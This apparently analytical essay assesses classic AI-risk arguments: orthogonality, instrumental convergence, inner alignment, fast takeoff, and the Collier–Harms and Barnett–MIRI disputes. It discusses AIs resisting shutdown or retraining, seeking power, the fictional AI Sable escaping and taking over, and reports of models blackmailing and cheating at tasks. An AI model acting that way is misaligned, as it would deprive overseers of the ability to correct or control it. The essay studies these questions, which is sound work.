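- Antoine Lavoisier found it hard to conceive of heat without a special fluid. Heat is the motion of molecules.

All three overestimated how much of the theory their results depended on. These are only three chosen cases, but they suggest that a mechanism isn't necessarily essential just because a proponent says it is. A proponent's later claim that the mechanism never mattered deserves at least as much suspicion, since the proponent then has a reputation to protect.

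Scientists often accept a theory because it beats all the rivals they know of, which is weak evidence if nobody has thought of the right one yet. Kyle Stanford calls this the *problem of unconceived alternatives*. A believer in AI risk may wrongly assume that a technology has to develop in one particular way, and a skeptic may wrongly assume that, since it didn't, nothing else could lead to the same result. But the possibility of an unknown route to disaster is hardly a reason to expect one.

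Anjan Chakravartty (2007) thinks a good answer to Laudan would also answer Stanford. If people can identify the parts of a theory that deserve belief, those parts should survive in whatever theory comes next, including one nobody has thought of yet.

### When several models agree

We can also check whether a conclusion depends on a mechanism by trying several mechanisms. The biologist Richard Levins recommended this in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966). Every mathematical model of a population leaves things out. Levins argued that if several models that leave out different things give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them.

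Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected that agreement among models is not by itself evidence of truth. If at least one of the models is true, anything they all imply is also true. But if all of them are false, they can easily agree on something false, perhaps because they share a bad assumption.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, separated what a group of models have in common from what varies between them. If the result stays the same across every plausible version of the varying part, it follows from the common part alone. The method is therefore a good way to find a broader premise, but showing that the premise is true takes separate evidence.

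Agreement among arguments is stronger evidence when they don't share the same weaknesses. Suppose each of three arguments has a 30% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If their only weakness is one shared assumption, that chance is still 30%.

Arguments can agree and still be wrong even when their weaknesses differ. Kelvin also estimated the age of the Sun, which he thought shone by releasing gravitational energy, and concluded that it could have kept up its present output for at most 100 million years. This agreed with his figure for the Earth and probably made him more confident. Both estimates were far too low, the Sun's because he didn't know about nuclear fusion and the Earth's because he ignored the flow of rock inside it. They were also so rough that their agreement was never strong evidence.

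Omohundro claimed that neural nets, theorem provers and genetic algorithms would all face the same pressures. This is the kind of argument Levins recommended, and it is open to Orzack and Sober's objection.

### A short test

Three questions help to decide whether a conclusion can survive the loss of its mechanism:

1. **Did its proponents state the broader premise or separate evidence in advance?** If they did, they can't have invented it to excuse the mistake.
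2. **Does the derivation work without the mechanism?** Replace the mechanism with the weakest claim that might do the same job, and go through the steps again.
3. **Did the conclusion change when the mechanism did?** A conclusion that really came from the mechanism should change once someone corrects it. If the conclusion stays the same, either it had other support or its proponents are protecting it, and the first two answers help to show which.

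| Conclusion | Other support stated in advance? | Works without the mechanism? | Change after the correction | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is about 100 million years old (Kelvin) | Yes, the Sun's age, but that was wrong too | No | Rose to billions of years | Low |
| Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s (Ehrlich) | No | No | Ehrlich pointed to chronic hunger instead | Low |
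| A disc's shadow has a bright spot (Fresnel) | Yes, that light is a wave | Yes | None | High |
| Continents move (Wegener) | Yes, fossils and rocks | Yes | They move as parts of plates | High |
| Handwashing prevents childbed fever (Semmelweis) | Yes, the fall in deaths | Yes | Doctors need to wash in more situations | High |

A broader premise may be true even if someone first states it after mispredicting the mechanism. But it needs its own evidence, and the premise has to be strong enough to support the original conclusion rather than a milder one.

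## Which premises of the argument depend on how AI is built?

The claims about what an AI could want and why it might seek power depend very little on how people build it. The claim about fast takeoff depends heavily on how people build AI, and so does part of the claim that people will get only one chance. Inner alignment matters more for the AI that companies now train than it would for a program written by hand.

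### An unchanged conclusion

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and it discusses modern neural networks at length. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier objected that the technology had changed completely since 2008 but Yudkowsky's conclusion had not. Collier does think, though, that future AIs "stand a real chance of taking over the world".

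The book relies on the idea that AIs are "grown, not crafted". Nobody writes a trained network's values by hand, so they may turn out strange. Collier replied that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AI. She asked why the book spends so much time on one kind of AI if both kinds lead to disaster.

In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Max Harms, a novelist who works at MIRI, answered that the core argument does not depend on any particular design. He went through the book's main points and concluded that none of them needs a fast takeoff. He thinks the book describes current systems because readers know them and because they show how little developers understand what they have made.

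In another reply, an online commenter says that the problem was originally to keep an AI's goals stable while it improved itself, and that deep learning added the problem of getting the intended goals into a trained system at all. According to the commenter, this made Yudkowsky more pessimistic. All three accounts include claims about what Yudkowsky used to argue, so his older texts can help settle the dispute.

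### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on how an AI is built. A hand-written program and a trained network are both points on Bostrom's graph of possible minds. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2006 draft book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

Most possible minds may not care about people, but this is evidence about the AI that companies will build only if they choose among those minds more or less at random. Garfinkel used airplane windows to explain the problem to Lempel and colleagues. If a plane has 100 windows that can each be open or shut, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and only one has every window shut. We would still be wrong to predict that planes will fly with open windows, because engineers aim to have them all shut.

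How well developers can give an AI the goals they intend depends on the method they use. Training on human text may lead to more humanlike goals than choosing goals at random would, but people disagree about how much this helps.

### Do capable agents maximize a utility function?

In classic arguments, an advanced AI is often described as an agent with a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest expected number. The main reasons for describing AI this way are called *coherence arguments*.

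Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap it likes. A trader can lead it around this circle forever and take three cents on every lap. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function when its preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

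- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third option into two gambles, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one it prefers.

Yudkowsky and others inferred that a sufficiently intelligent AI would get rid of any preferences that let others exploit it, and would become a utility maximizer. If this inference were sound, it would apply to every kind of AI.

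Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that the theorem rules out no behavior if utility can depend on the whole history of the world. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to every other history, but it isn't trying to achieve anything in the ordinary sense. To conclude that an agent is dangerous, one has to assume also that its utility function concerns something like the number of paperclips in the world, and the theorem gives no reason to assume that.

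Richard Ngo made a similar objection in 2019. If preferences can be about whole sequences of events, no behavior counts as incoherent. If they can only be about the state of the world at one moment, it is unclear why an intelligent system's preferences should be coherent. Intelligent people often care about how something came about as well as the result, for example when they keep a promise.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI would be a single agent. He argued in 2019 that superhuman ability could come from many AI services that each do a limited task. A collection of such services need not pursue any one goal, even if every service is extremely capable.

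These objections defeat the claim that intelligence alone makes a system seek goals, but as Shah acknowledged, people may build goal-seeking systems anyway. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) relies on this possibility instead of on a theorem. It argues that solving problems over a long period is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior", because plans keep running into obstacles and only a persistent system will finish. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes tactics when an opponent blocks it but keeps playing to win. Companies want AI that can finish long projects, so they have a reason to build goal-seeking systems.

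This argument has grown stronger since language models began to work as agents. But an agent that gets around every obstacle to finishing a software project may have no preferences about the world after the project ends. Much of what companies sell still fits Drexler's picture of AI that does limited tasks. So the modern case, unlike the coherence arguments, depends on what people choose to build.

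### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence mostly with examples. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) formalized the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and always acts optimally. They defined the power of a state as the reward an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

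For example, suppose an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. Its reward depends only on which final state it reaches, and the reward for each state is drawn at random from the same distribution. Each of the ten states is then equally likely to be the best one, so staying on is the best plan for nine out of ten sets of rewards, even though nobody gave the agent a goal of surviving.

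The theorem doesn't require reward functions to be drawn at random. It applies to any reward function and considers all the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states. If staying on can lead to every outcome that switching off can, up to a relabeling of states, and to others as well, then at least half of the reassignments favor staying on.

The proof holds for neural networks and hand-written code alike. Its limits lie elsewhere:

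1. The agents act optimally, which real systems don't. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing a system's goal can redirect it toward different outcomes.
2. The theorem counts possible goals, and training does not pick goals by counting. Garfinkel's point about airplane windows applies here too.
3. Goals have to be about states of the world. If they can be about whole sequences of actions and observations, as in Shah's example of the twitching robot, the tendency can disappear.
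4. Keeping options open is much milder than taking resources from people by force, and the simple models contain no people who might resist or bargain.

Turner has since warned against using these theorems as evidence about what trained AI systems will do.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) tested Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence*, using decision theory and agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that such agents lean toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping their present desires, and toward choices that give them more options later. Only the second tendency is on Bostrom's list, and Gallow found no general tendency toward the other items. He concluded that the three tendencies only weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

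Turner and Gallow agree that having more options is useful for many goals. In practice, money, computers and freedom from interference usually give an agent more options, so Omohundro's informal argument is still reasonable for a capable agent with long-term goals. But that is a judgment about the agent's circumstances, and neither Turner's results nor Gallow's prove that the agent will try to take over.

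### Would an AI keep its goals?

Collier writes that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected an AI to undergo "a sudden and extreme value shift" as it rapidly improved itself. Harms replied that, as far as he remembered, this was never the argument.

The 2006 draft mostly supports Harms. In it, Yudkowsky argued that being able to rewrite its own code would not give an AI a motive to change its goals. As an analogy, he said he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues repeated the argument with Gandhi refusing the pill. They concluded that most utility functions should be stable, as long as the AI can correctly predict the effects of its changes. On this view, the challenge is to choose the right goals at the start.

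They did worry that an AI might corrupt its goals by accident while changing its own code. It might make a million changes in a row, and none could have catastrophic effects if the AI was to stay safe. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the AI would have only about a 37% chance of keeping them intact. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could check its changes with formal proofs, as engineers do for computer chip designs.

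Yudkowsky's earlier *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) also lists self-modification without a fixed target among the ways to wipe out humanity. So Harms's "never" is a little too strong, though a change in values was one of several dangers.

Collier adds that Soares still believed in a value shift as of 2022. That year, Soares predicted a "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem*, in which an AI's abilities begin to work far outside the settings it was trained in but its alignment fails to carry over. This differs from a value shift because the AI's goals need not change. They may have been wrong all along, in a way that made no difference during training. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review, also presents the opposite case, that alignment carries over further than ability does, and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people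 will supervise the AI.

The pill argument works best for an AI that has definite goals, knows what they are and can predict how a change would affect them. A seed AI with its utility function written in its code might meet all three conditions, but a language model may meet none. Developers currently make most of the changes to a language model, and MIRI now applies the argument to those changes, predicting that a capable AI would resist being retrained.

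Goal stability can also make fast takeoff less likely. Vaniver (2025), commenting on Collier's review, notes that the book's fictional AI, Sable, considers improving itself rapidly but decides against it because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem. An AI that protects its goals as strongly as the theory predicts, but can't find them among billions of numbers, has a reason not to build a smarter successor. A hand-written AI would have less trouble finding its goals.

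### Inner alignment

A programmer who writes a goal into code may choose a bad one, but the code will contain it, whereas training doesn't guarantee that an AI will have the goal its developers chose. MIRI calls inner alignment the more fundamental problem today because developers can't reliably give an AI even a badly chosen goal. It compares training with evolution, which favored people who ate well and left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste stopped being a good guide to nutrition once people could make junk food.

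Yudkowsky raised this problem before deep learning succeeded. His 2006 draft describes researchers who pile up working algorithms, much as natural selection piles up mutations, without deeply understanding the combined system. He wrote that this could lead to global catastrophe if they wrongly believed the result would be friendly. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* warns that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Collier is therefore wrong to suggest that the older argument considered only crafted AI.

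Yudkowsky gave the most detailed version in a June 2006 email to Bill Hibbard, who had proposed training AI to recognize human happiness and then to value it. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns from three pictures of smiles, labeled as good examples, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labeled as bad ones. The AI later becomes superintelligent and encounters galaxies, tiny factories and molecule-sized smiley faces. Both "only human smiles are good" and "human smiles and smiley faces are good" fit all fifteen training examples.

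A more intelligent AI could easily tell a face from a smiley, but the new pictures would not show which rule its trainers had in mind. "You cannot throw computing power at this problem", Yudkowsky wrote. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* accused him of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework in which an AI learns from rewards, with one particular kind of neural network. That is a fair complaint about the example, but the problem is more general, because any system that learns from examples has to choose between rules that fit them equally well. We need experiments to find out how often modern training leads to the wrong rule.

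In the same email, Yudkowsky said he doubted that reinforcement learning was enough to produce intelligence. So he saw a danger in trained AI even though he expected another method to succeed, and he passes the test of having stated the broader premise in advance.

The commenter who separated the two problems is roughly right about the history, although the new problem predates the success of deep learning. The claim about Yudkowsky's growing pessimism is also plausible, because his institute had hoped for strong guarantees about an AI's motivations, and nobody knows how to get these for a trained network. The commenter remembered Yudkowsky saying something similar in a tweet but couldn't find it.

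Yudkowsky became more confident of disaster after mispredicting how people would build AI, which can be consistent even though it may seem suspicious. Suppose someone thinks crafted and grown AI are equally likely, and gives disaster a 40% chance with crafted AI and 90% with grown AI. Their overall estimate is 65%, which should rise to 90% if grown AI arrives and fall to 40% if crafted AI does. Yudkowsky's texts from 2006 and 2010 give no separate figures for the two cases, so readers can check the direction of his change but not its size.

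### Fast takeoff

Harms is right that the 2025 book's argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. In the book's scenario, no explosion happens until the AI controls the planet. According to the book's online supplement (quoted in a reply to Vaniver), the argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. Whether this happens quickly or slowly "doesn't matter much".

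The speed of takeoff mattered more in the older texts. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that many AI designs could cause extinction "if developed to the point of an intelligence explosion". They suggested that the first AI with humanlike research ability might become superintelligent before researchers and policymakers could develop adequate safety measures. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky treated the possibility of a very fast increase in intelligence as one of the most critical points about the danger. Garfinkel's view that fast takeoff was central therefore describes this literature better than Harms's view does.

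So the conclusion stayed the same while one of its main premises became optional. That would be legitimate if the remaining premises were strong enough alone, but Collier objects that the book doesn't show that they are.

The premise of fast takeoff depends partly on how AI is built. Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) describes an AI that becomes able to improve itself and then grows nearly to the limits of its current hardware. This requires hardware with a lot of unused potential and an AI that can rewrite its own workings to use it.

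A comparison with nuclear chain reactions in the 2006 draft is more general. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to *k* further improvements. If *k* is less than 1, a single improvement eventually produces a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

At *k* = 0.9994, the total is about 1,667. At *k* = 1.0006, it grows until something else stops the process. The same sum applies to a company whose models help to design their successors, so the absence of a seed AI does not refute the argument. But nobody has measured *k*. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 post objected that an AI could improve itself without setting off a cascade, as would happen if *k* stayed below 1.

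Collier also notes that AIs were expected to spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, but have spent years there. The 2006 draft describes that range as a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human. Yudkowsky added that he did not find one exact scenario plausible, in which an AI would cross the range in about a month. Still, the years AIs have spent there count against his picture of the scale.

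They also disagree about computing power. Collier attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares the belief that an AI able to improve its own code would hardly be limited by its hardware. Harms said he had never heard anyone seriously suggest this. In 2010, Yudkowsky's institute expected a hardware glut, which is closer to Collier's description. But the book proposes banning anyone from owning more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, which would be pointless if computing power didn't matter. Companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, so such a low limit may also reflect the older worry that better algorithms could make a few chips dangerous.

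### Only one chance

Collier argues that if AI improves gradually, people will get more than one chance to make it safe. Harms compares the situation to an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers may have learned a lot from earlier spacecraft, but if the only mission that can deflect the asteroid fails, everyone dies.

The premise combines two claims. One is that people can't undo a mistake with an AI that is able and willing to take over the world, which is true however fast AI improves. The other is that experience with weaker AIs won't prepare people well enough to avoid that mistake, which does depend on how fast AI improves.

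In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could take over. A takeover might require biological engineering that depends on slow laboratory experiments, and its success would also depend on how people and other AIs responded. She withdrew her claim that the book needs an intelligence explosion, but said it still needs a "radical discontinuity". In the book's scenario, an AI called Sable gains the ability one night to escape and carry out a plan for taking over the world.

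Another participant pointed out that the book describes earlier models having similar thoughts, and that even if AI progress is gradual, some AI has to be the first whose plan works. Collier replied that if Sable only does more of what earlier models did, studying those models should help people contain it. MIRI thinks such study has a basic limit, because an AI that can take over is in a different situation from one that can't. It compares testing weaker AIs to giving someone power in a board game to see whether they would abuse real power.

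One commenter rejected the idea of a decisive AI, arguing that control will pass to AIs gradually and that people can correct each release before the next. Someone replied that the argument needs only a first attempt at which failure would be fatal, whichever system is involved. One can answer that safeguards will always keep failures from becoming fatal, so no such attempt will happen, or that people will be ready when one does. Another commenter warned that the point of no return could come long before a visible takeover, as economies become dependent on AI.

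A gradual transition could even involve a greater number of dangerous attempts. If ten AI systems are each capable of taking over, and each has an independent 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all ten are safe is only about 60%, though the safe ones might be able to stop the others. A fatal mistake therefore does not require one AI to race ahead, but if one did, people would have less practice and fewer allies.

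### The title and the thesis

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, read literally, applies to any superintelligence, however people build it. Its defenders often make a narrower claim. MIRI predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", but later in the same document it says that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively.

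The narrow thesis is partly a mechanism claim, because it concerns AI built with roughly today's methods. To support the title, one also has to show that superintelligence will arrive before the methods improve much, or that the improvements won't be enough. Suppose disaster has a 95% chance with today's methods and a 30% chance with much better ones. If the better methods have an even chance of arriving in time, the overall risk is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 30%, or 62.5%. That risk would still be terrible, but disaster would be far from certain.

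Harms doesn't think the narrow wording is enough to support the title, because what matters is how good people will be at alignment when someone first builds superintelligence. He agreed with Collier that the book does not show that disaster is certain, and Collier said she would accept that there is "an unacceptably high chance we might all die". Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how much people can learn before the decisive attempt.

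MIRI also says safe superintelligence should be possible in principle, perhaps after several generations of research. So even by MIRI's own account, the outcome depends on how people build superintelligence.

| Premise | Dependence on how AI is built | Current standing |
|---|---|---|
| Almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence (orthogonality thesis) | None | Plausible, but says little about which goals an AI will have |
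| Capable agents maximize a utility function | Little in the original argument; the modern version depends on people building persistent agents | The coherence arguments don't establish it; demand for agents gives a weaker version better support |
| Many goals give reasons to seek power (instrumental convergence) | Little, once an AI has long-term goals and plans well | Reasonable as a tendency; the formal results don't show that an AI would try to take over |
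| An AI will protect its goals | Moderate; clearest for an AI with explicit goals | Plausible for a capable agent with settled goals, less clear for language models |
| Training may produce the wrong goals (inner alignment) | High; specific to trained AI | Stated by 2006 and more relevant now; how often it happens is disputed |
| AI will go from below to far above human level very quickly (fast takeoff) | High, though AI-assisted research offers another route | Not observed so far; still possible |
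| People get only one chance | Partial; speed and the number of rival AIs affect how much people can learn first | A successful takeover would be irreversible; whether earlier experience will be enough is open |

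## Did language models show that human values are easy to specify?

Language models have made it much easier to get a usable description of ordinary human values, which MIRI had treated as a hard problem. They haven't shown that an AI will care about those values, or that the description would stay reliable if a superintelligent AI used it to choose among plans no human has thought of. People disagree about what MIRI's old texts predicted, and the texts support each side on different points.

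### The outcome pump

*But exactly how complex and fragile*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes the traditional argument. Human value is complex, so people find it hard to write down what kind of future they want. It is also fragile, so most futures that fit a slightly wrong description would be worthless.

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), illustrated the problem with an imaginary device called the outcome pump. It contains a time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also set a different reset probability for each outcome. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times as often as heads.

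In the story, your mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so you show it her photo and make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body away from the center, as you specified. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

The pump can make a very rare disaster more likely than an ordinary rescue. Suppose that without the pump, firefighters would save her one time in 100 and the gas main would explode one time in a million. An explosion would carry her much farther than a rescue would, so the pump might keep one explosion in a thousand but only one rescue in a billion. An explosion would then be 100 times as likely as a rescue.

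You want your mother to be alive, but you also want her uninjured and not traumatized, and you don't want a stranger to die in her place. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality. A complete description of your judgments would be finite, because your brain is finite, but it would be long.

### Barnett's argument

A modern language model would not suggest blowing up the building. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that this kind of common sense should make MIRI more optimistic.

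Barnett, an AI researcher, separates three achievements that are easy to confuse. A system *understands* human values if it has an accurate internal picture of them, though it might lie about them or stay silent. People have a *specification* of human values if they can use something, such as a scoring function, to tell good outcomes from bad ones. A system *cares* about human values if it actually pursues them. The argument then has five steps:

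1. MIRI expected both specifying human values and getting an AI to care about them to be hard.
2. GPT-4 answers ethical questions sensibly, and it usually does what people mean rather than what they literally say.
3. It gives its answers openly, so people can use them to judge outcomes.
4. It therefore comes close to a specification that is about as good as an ordinary person's judgment.
5. One of MIRI's two hard problems has turned out to be easier than MIRI expected, so MIRI should think that alignment as a whole is somewhat easier too.

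Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand them. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how anyone would use such a specification. One possibility was to have a language model score outcomes and then train a second AI on the scores. Barnett thought this general strategy was more likely than not to work if people also solved inner alignment and several other problems. Kokotajlo replied that inner alignment, as Barnett described it, sounded like basically the whole alignment problem.

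### MIRI's replies

Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict which outcomes people would approve of. He said the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, and nobody knows how to reliably put even something simple there. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need them, but having them would not make it possible to build. In May 2024 he added a note to the outcome pump essay to explain that it was about the complexity of human values, not what a superintelligence could understand.

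Soares estimated that choosing a good goal was less than 20% of the problem, and that most of the rest was inner alignment. He thought the hard part of choosing a goal was finding one that stays good when something very powerful pursues it, rather than answering everyday moral questions.

Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI, asked what people had gained from language models, since an AI could already ask a human which outcomes are good. One participant answered that a person consulted by phone would be slow and wouldn't know the details of the situation, while developers can build a language model into the system. That is an advantage because training may require millions of judgments, but the model's judgments may be no better than a person's.

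Barnett complained that all three had misread him as saying that MIRI expected AI not to understand human values. The complaint was largely fair. Soares eventually restated the argument in a form Barnett accepted as close to what he meant, but still disagreed with it.

### What counts as "human values"?

Another commenter noticed that the two sides were using "human values" differently. Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked about their values or how they would act in a given situation. MIRI often meant what people would want if they knew more and had thought for much longer, which Yudkowsky calls *coherent extrapolated volition*. GPT-4 could supply values in Barnett's sense, but MIRI's sense might require new moral ideas, which the commenter thought would be about as hard to produce as new scientific ones.

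Yudkowsky already used the more demanding meaning in 2008. He wrote that no set of training examples could fully show an AI what "good" means, because people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases and would have to argue about them.

Barnett replied that surviving doesn't require a perfect account of morality. Yudkowsky himself has said he would accept an AI that performed one crucial task if its chance of killing over a billion people was less than 50%. The outcome pump essay is also about the judgments you would make yourself, which are already in your brain.

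This is a good reason not to demand perfection. But it doesn't show that an ordinary person's judgment is enough, because even a modest goal may need a very reliable specification if the AI searches hard for ways to achieve it. Suppose a scoring function is wrong about one plan in a million, and each of those plans is terrible but scores higher than any good one. Someone who uses the function to check a single random plan will almost certainly get an accurate score. An AI that examines ten million random plans and picks the highest-scoring one has about a 99.995% chance of picking a terrible one. A scoring function can therefore do extremely well on ordinary questions and still be dangerous to maximize.

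The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raises a different problem. A superintelligent AI would probably have options that people could never have imagined, and human concepts might fit those options badly. A specification that copied human judgment perfectly could still fail in such cases, because people have no clear judgment about them.

Both objections are weaker for an AI that considers only a few plans of a familiar kind. Barnett accepts that pushing a human-level specification to extremes could cause strange failures. He hopes people could first build millions of AIs with roughly human abilities and good values, which would then help solve the problem.

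### What the old texts support

MIRI's texts are good evidence for Barnett's claim that MIRI treated specification as a serious problem. Taylor and colleagues (2016), writing at MIRI, named "specifying the right kind of objective functions" as one of two major obstacles to alignment. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein first written at MIRI in 2014, has a main section called "Value Specification".

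In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a "pretty realistic" fictional picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. Current language models rarely misread simple requests in this way.

The texts also support MIRI's claim that it expected AI to understand people. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a system's ability to work out the intended goals would not be enough, and that its designers would also have to make it pursue them. They compared such a system to people who learn that sex evolved for reproduction and still use contraception. In an essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky wrote that cognitive power alone would not stop an AI from producing results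 nobody wanted.

Outsiders understood Yudkowsky this way before GPT-4 existed. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion from about 2015, a commenter explained his view that an AI with the goal of making humans happy would put everyone on a dopamine drip. The AI would understand perfectly well that its programmers didn't want this, but it wouldn't care.

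Some of the quoted passages are weaker evidence than the people quoting them suggest. Barnett quotes Soares as writing that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Bensinger pointed out that the surrounding text is about the more technical problem of finding the part of an AI's model that represents a person's preferences and connecting it to the AI's goals. The connection would also have to hold when the AI changes how it represents the world. For example, an AI that values diamonds might identify them by their carbon atoms. If it later describes matter as protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer recognize anything as a diamond. GPT-4's sensible answers don't show that anyone can solve this problem.

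Soares defended himself by quoting the same paper's abstract, which says that even a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended." But that sentence isn't in the original abstract, in MIRI's *New report* (2015). Soares wrote there that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", but that the fit between human intentions and the formal specification "could be poor". Even the later abstract opens by warning that programmed goals can easily fall short of what programmers intend. Soares had both problems in mind, and the original abstract emphasizes Barnett's more.

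A 2013 essay by Bensinger also supports both sides. It describes a superintelligence that keeps the flawed goal its programmers wrote, long after it becomes smart enough to know what they meant. The essay supports MIRI's account because the AI has no trouble understanding people, but it also supports Barnett's because the disaster happens when the programmers specify the wrong goal.

MIRI did not foresee the order in which these abilities would arrive. In 2010 someone told Yudkowsky that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and he answered, "Well said." Bensinger acknowledges that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to use language as well as GPT-4 before it could match humans at science. This wrong mechanism claim matters for safety because people can now use an AI's grasp of human values while the AI is still too weak to take over.

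Deciding whether it was also an important part of the argument is much harder. Bensinger is fairly sure that Yudkowsky, if told in 2008 that AI would master language early, would not have thought this solved a major part of the problem. Nobody asked him at the time, so we can't check. But a later reviewer of Barnett's post, who had shared the early view, wrote that in 2007 "we" thought it would be impossible to extract approximate human values safely into a convenient form, and that language models had done it by 2023. Tetlock's experts often misremembered their own forecasts, so the old texts deserve more weight than anyone's memory.

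### How large a discount does this justify?

If Barnett is right, specifying human values has become a much smaller obstacle, but the effect on the overall risk depends on how hard it is to make an AI care about those values. Suppose people avoid disaster only if they specify human values well enough and also get an AI to care about them. Someone might have given the first a 50% chance, and the second a 20% chance if the first succeeded, which makes the chance of disaster 90%. If language models raise the first figure to 95% while the second stays at 20%, the chance of disaster falls only to 81%.

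Barnett also defends a stronger view in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He finds it more plausible that GPT-4's good behavior generalizes naturally than that it predicts human morality without caring about it. He adds that judging an action is usually easier than coming up with one, so people should be able to check AIs slightly smarter than themselves and correct them during training. If this raised the chance of getting an AI to care about human morality from 20% to 60%, the discount would be much larger.

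| View | Chance of a good enough specification | Chance that the AI then cares | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before language models | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| MIRI is right | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| Barnett's argument about specification is right | 95% | 20% | 81% |
| Barnett's stronger view is right | 95% | 60% | 43% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that if the dispute about specification were settled in Barnett's favor, someone who already thought the main difficulty was making an AI care should apply only a fairly small discount. Someone who became worried because of stories about burning buildings and flooded rooms should apply a larger one. Even if MIRI is right about what it meant, that person was relying on a problem that now looks much easier, and needs a separate reason to think an AI won't care.

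## Does the behaviour of language models support the older arguments?

The behaviour of language models gives the older arguments some support. Models sometimes resort to blackmail, cheat at tasks and resist being shut down, which would be surprising if trained AI simply did as it was told. But these failures look more like human vices, or reckless efforts to finish a job, than like the steady pursuit of power that Omohundro and Bostrom described.

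### Three views to compare

A finding supports a view only if it was more probable on that view than on its rivals. Three views matter here:

- On the *older view*, a capable agent with almost any goal will try to survive, gain resources and avoid being changed, and will hide this when hiding helps.
- On the *obedience view*, a trained model does what its developers trained it to do and what its users ask.
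- On the *imitation view*, a model mostly reproduces what it learned from human writing, which includes plenty of lying, cheating and revenge.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) defend a version of the imitation view in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents, and they open by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world.

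The same result can be strong evidence against the obedience view and almost no evidence against the imitation view. When people disagree about what an experiment shows, they are often comparing the older view with different alternatives.

### Blackmail and shutdown

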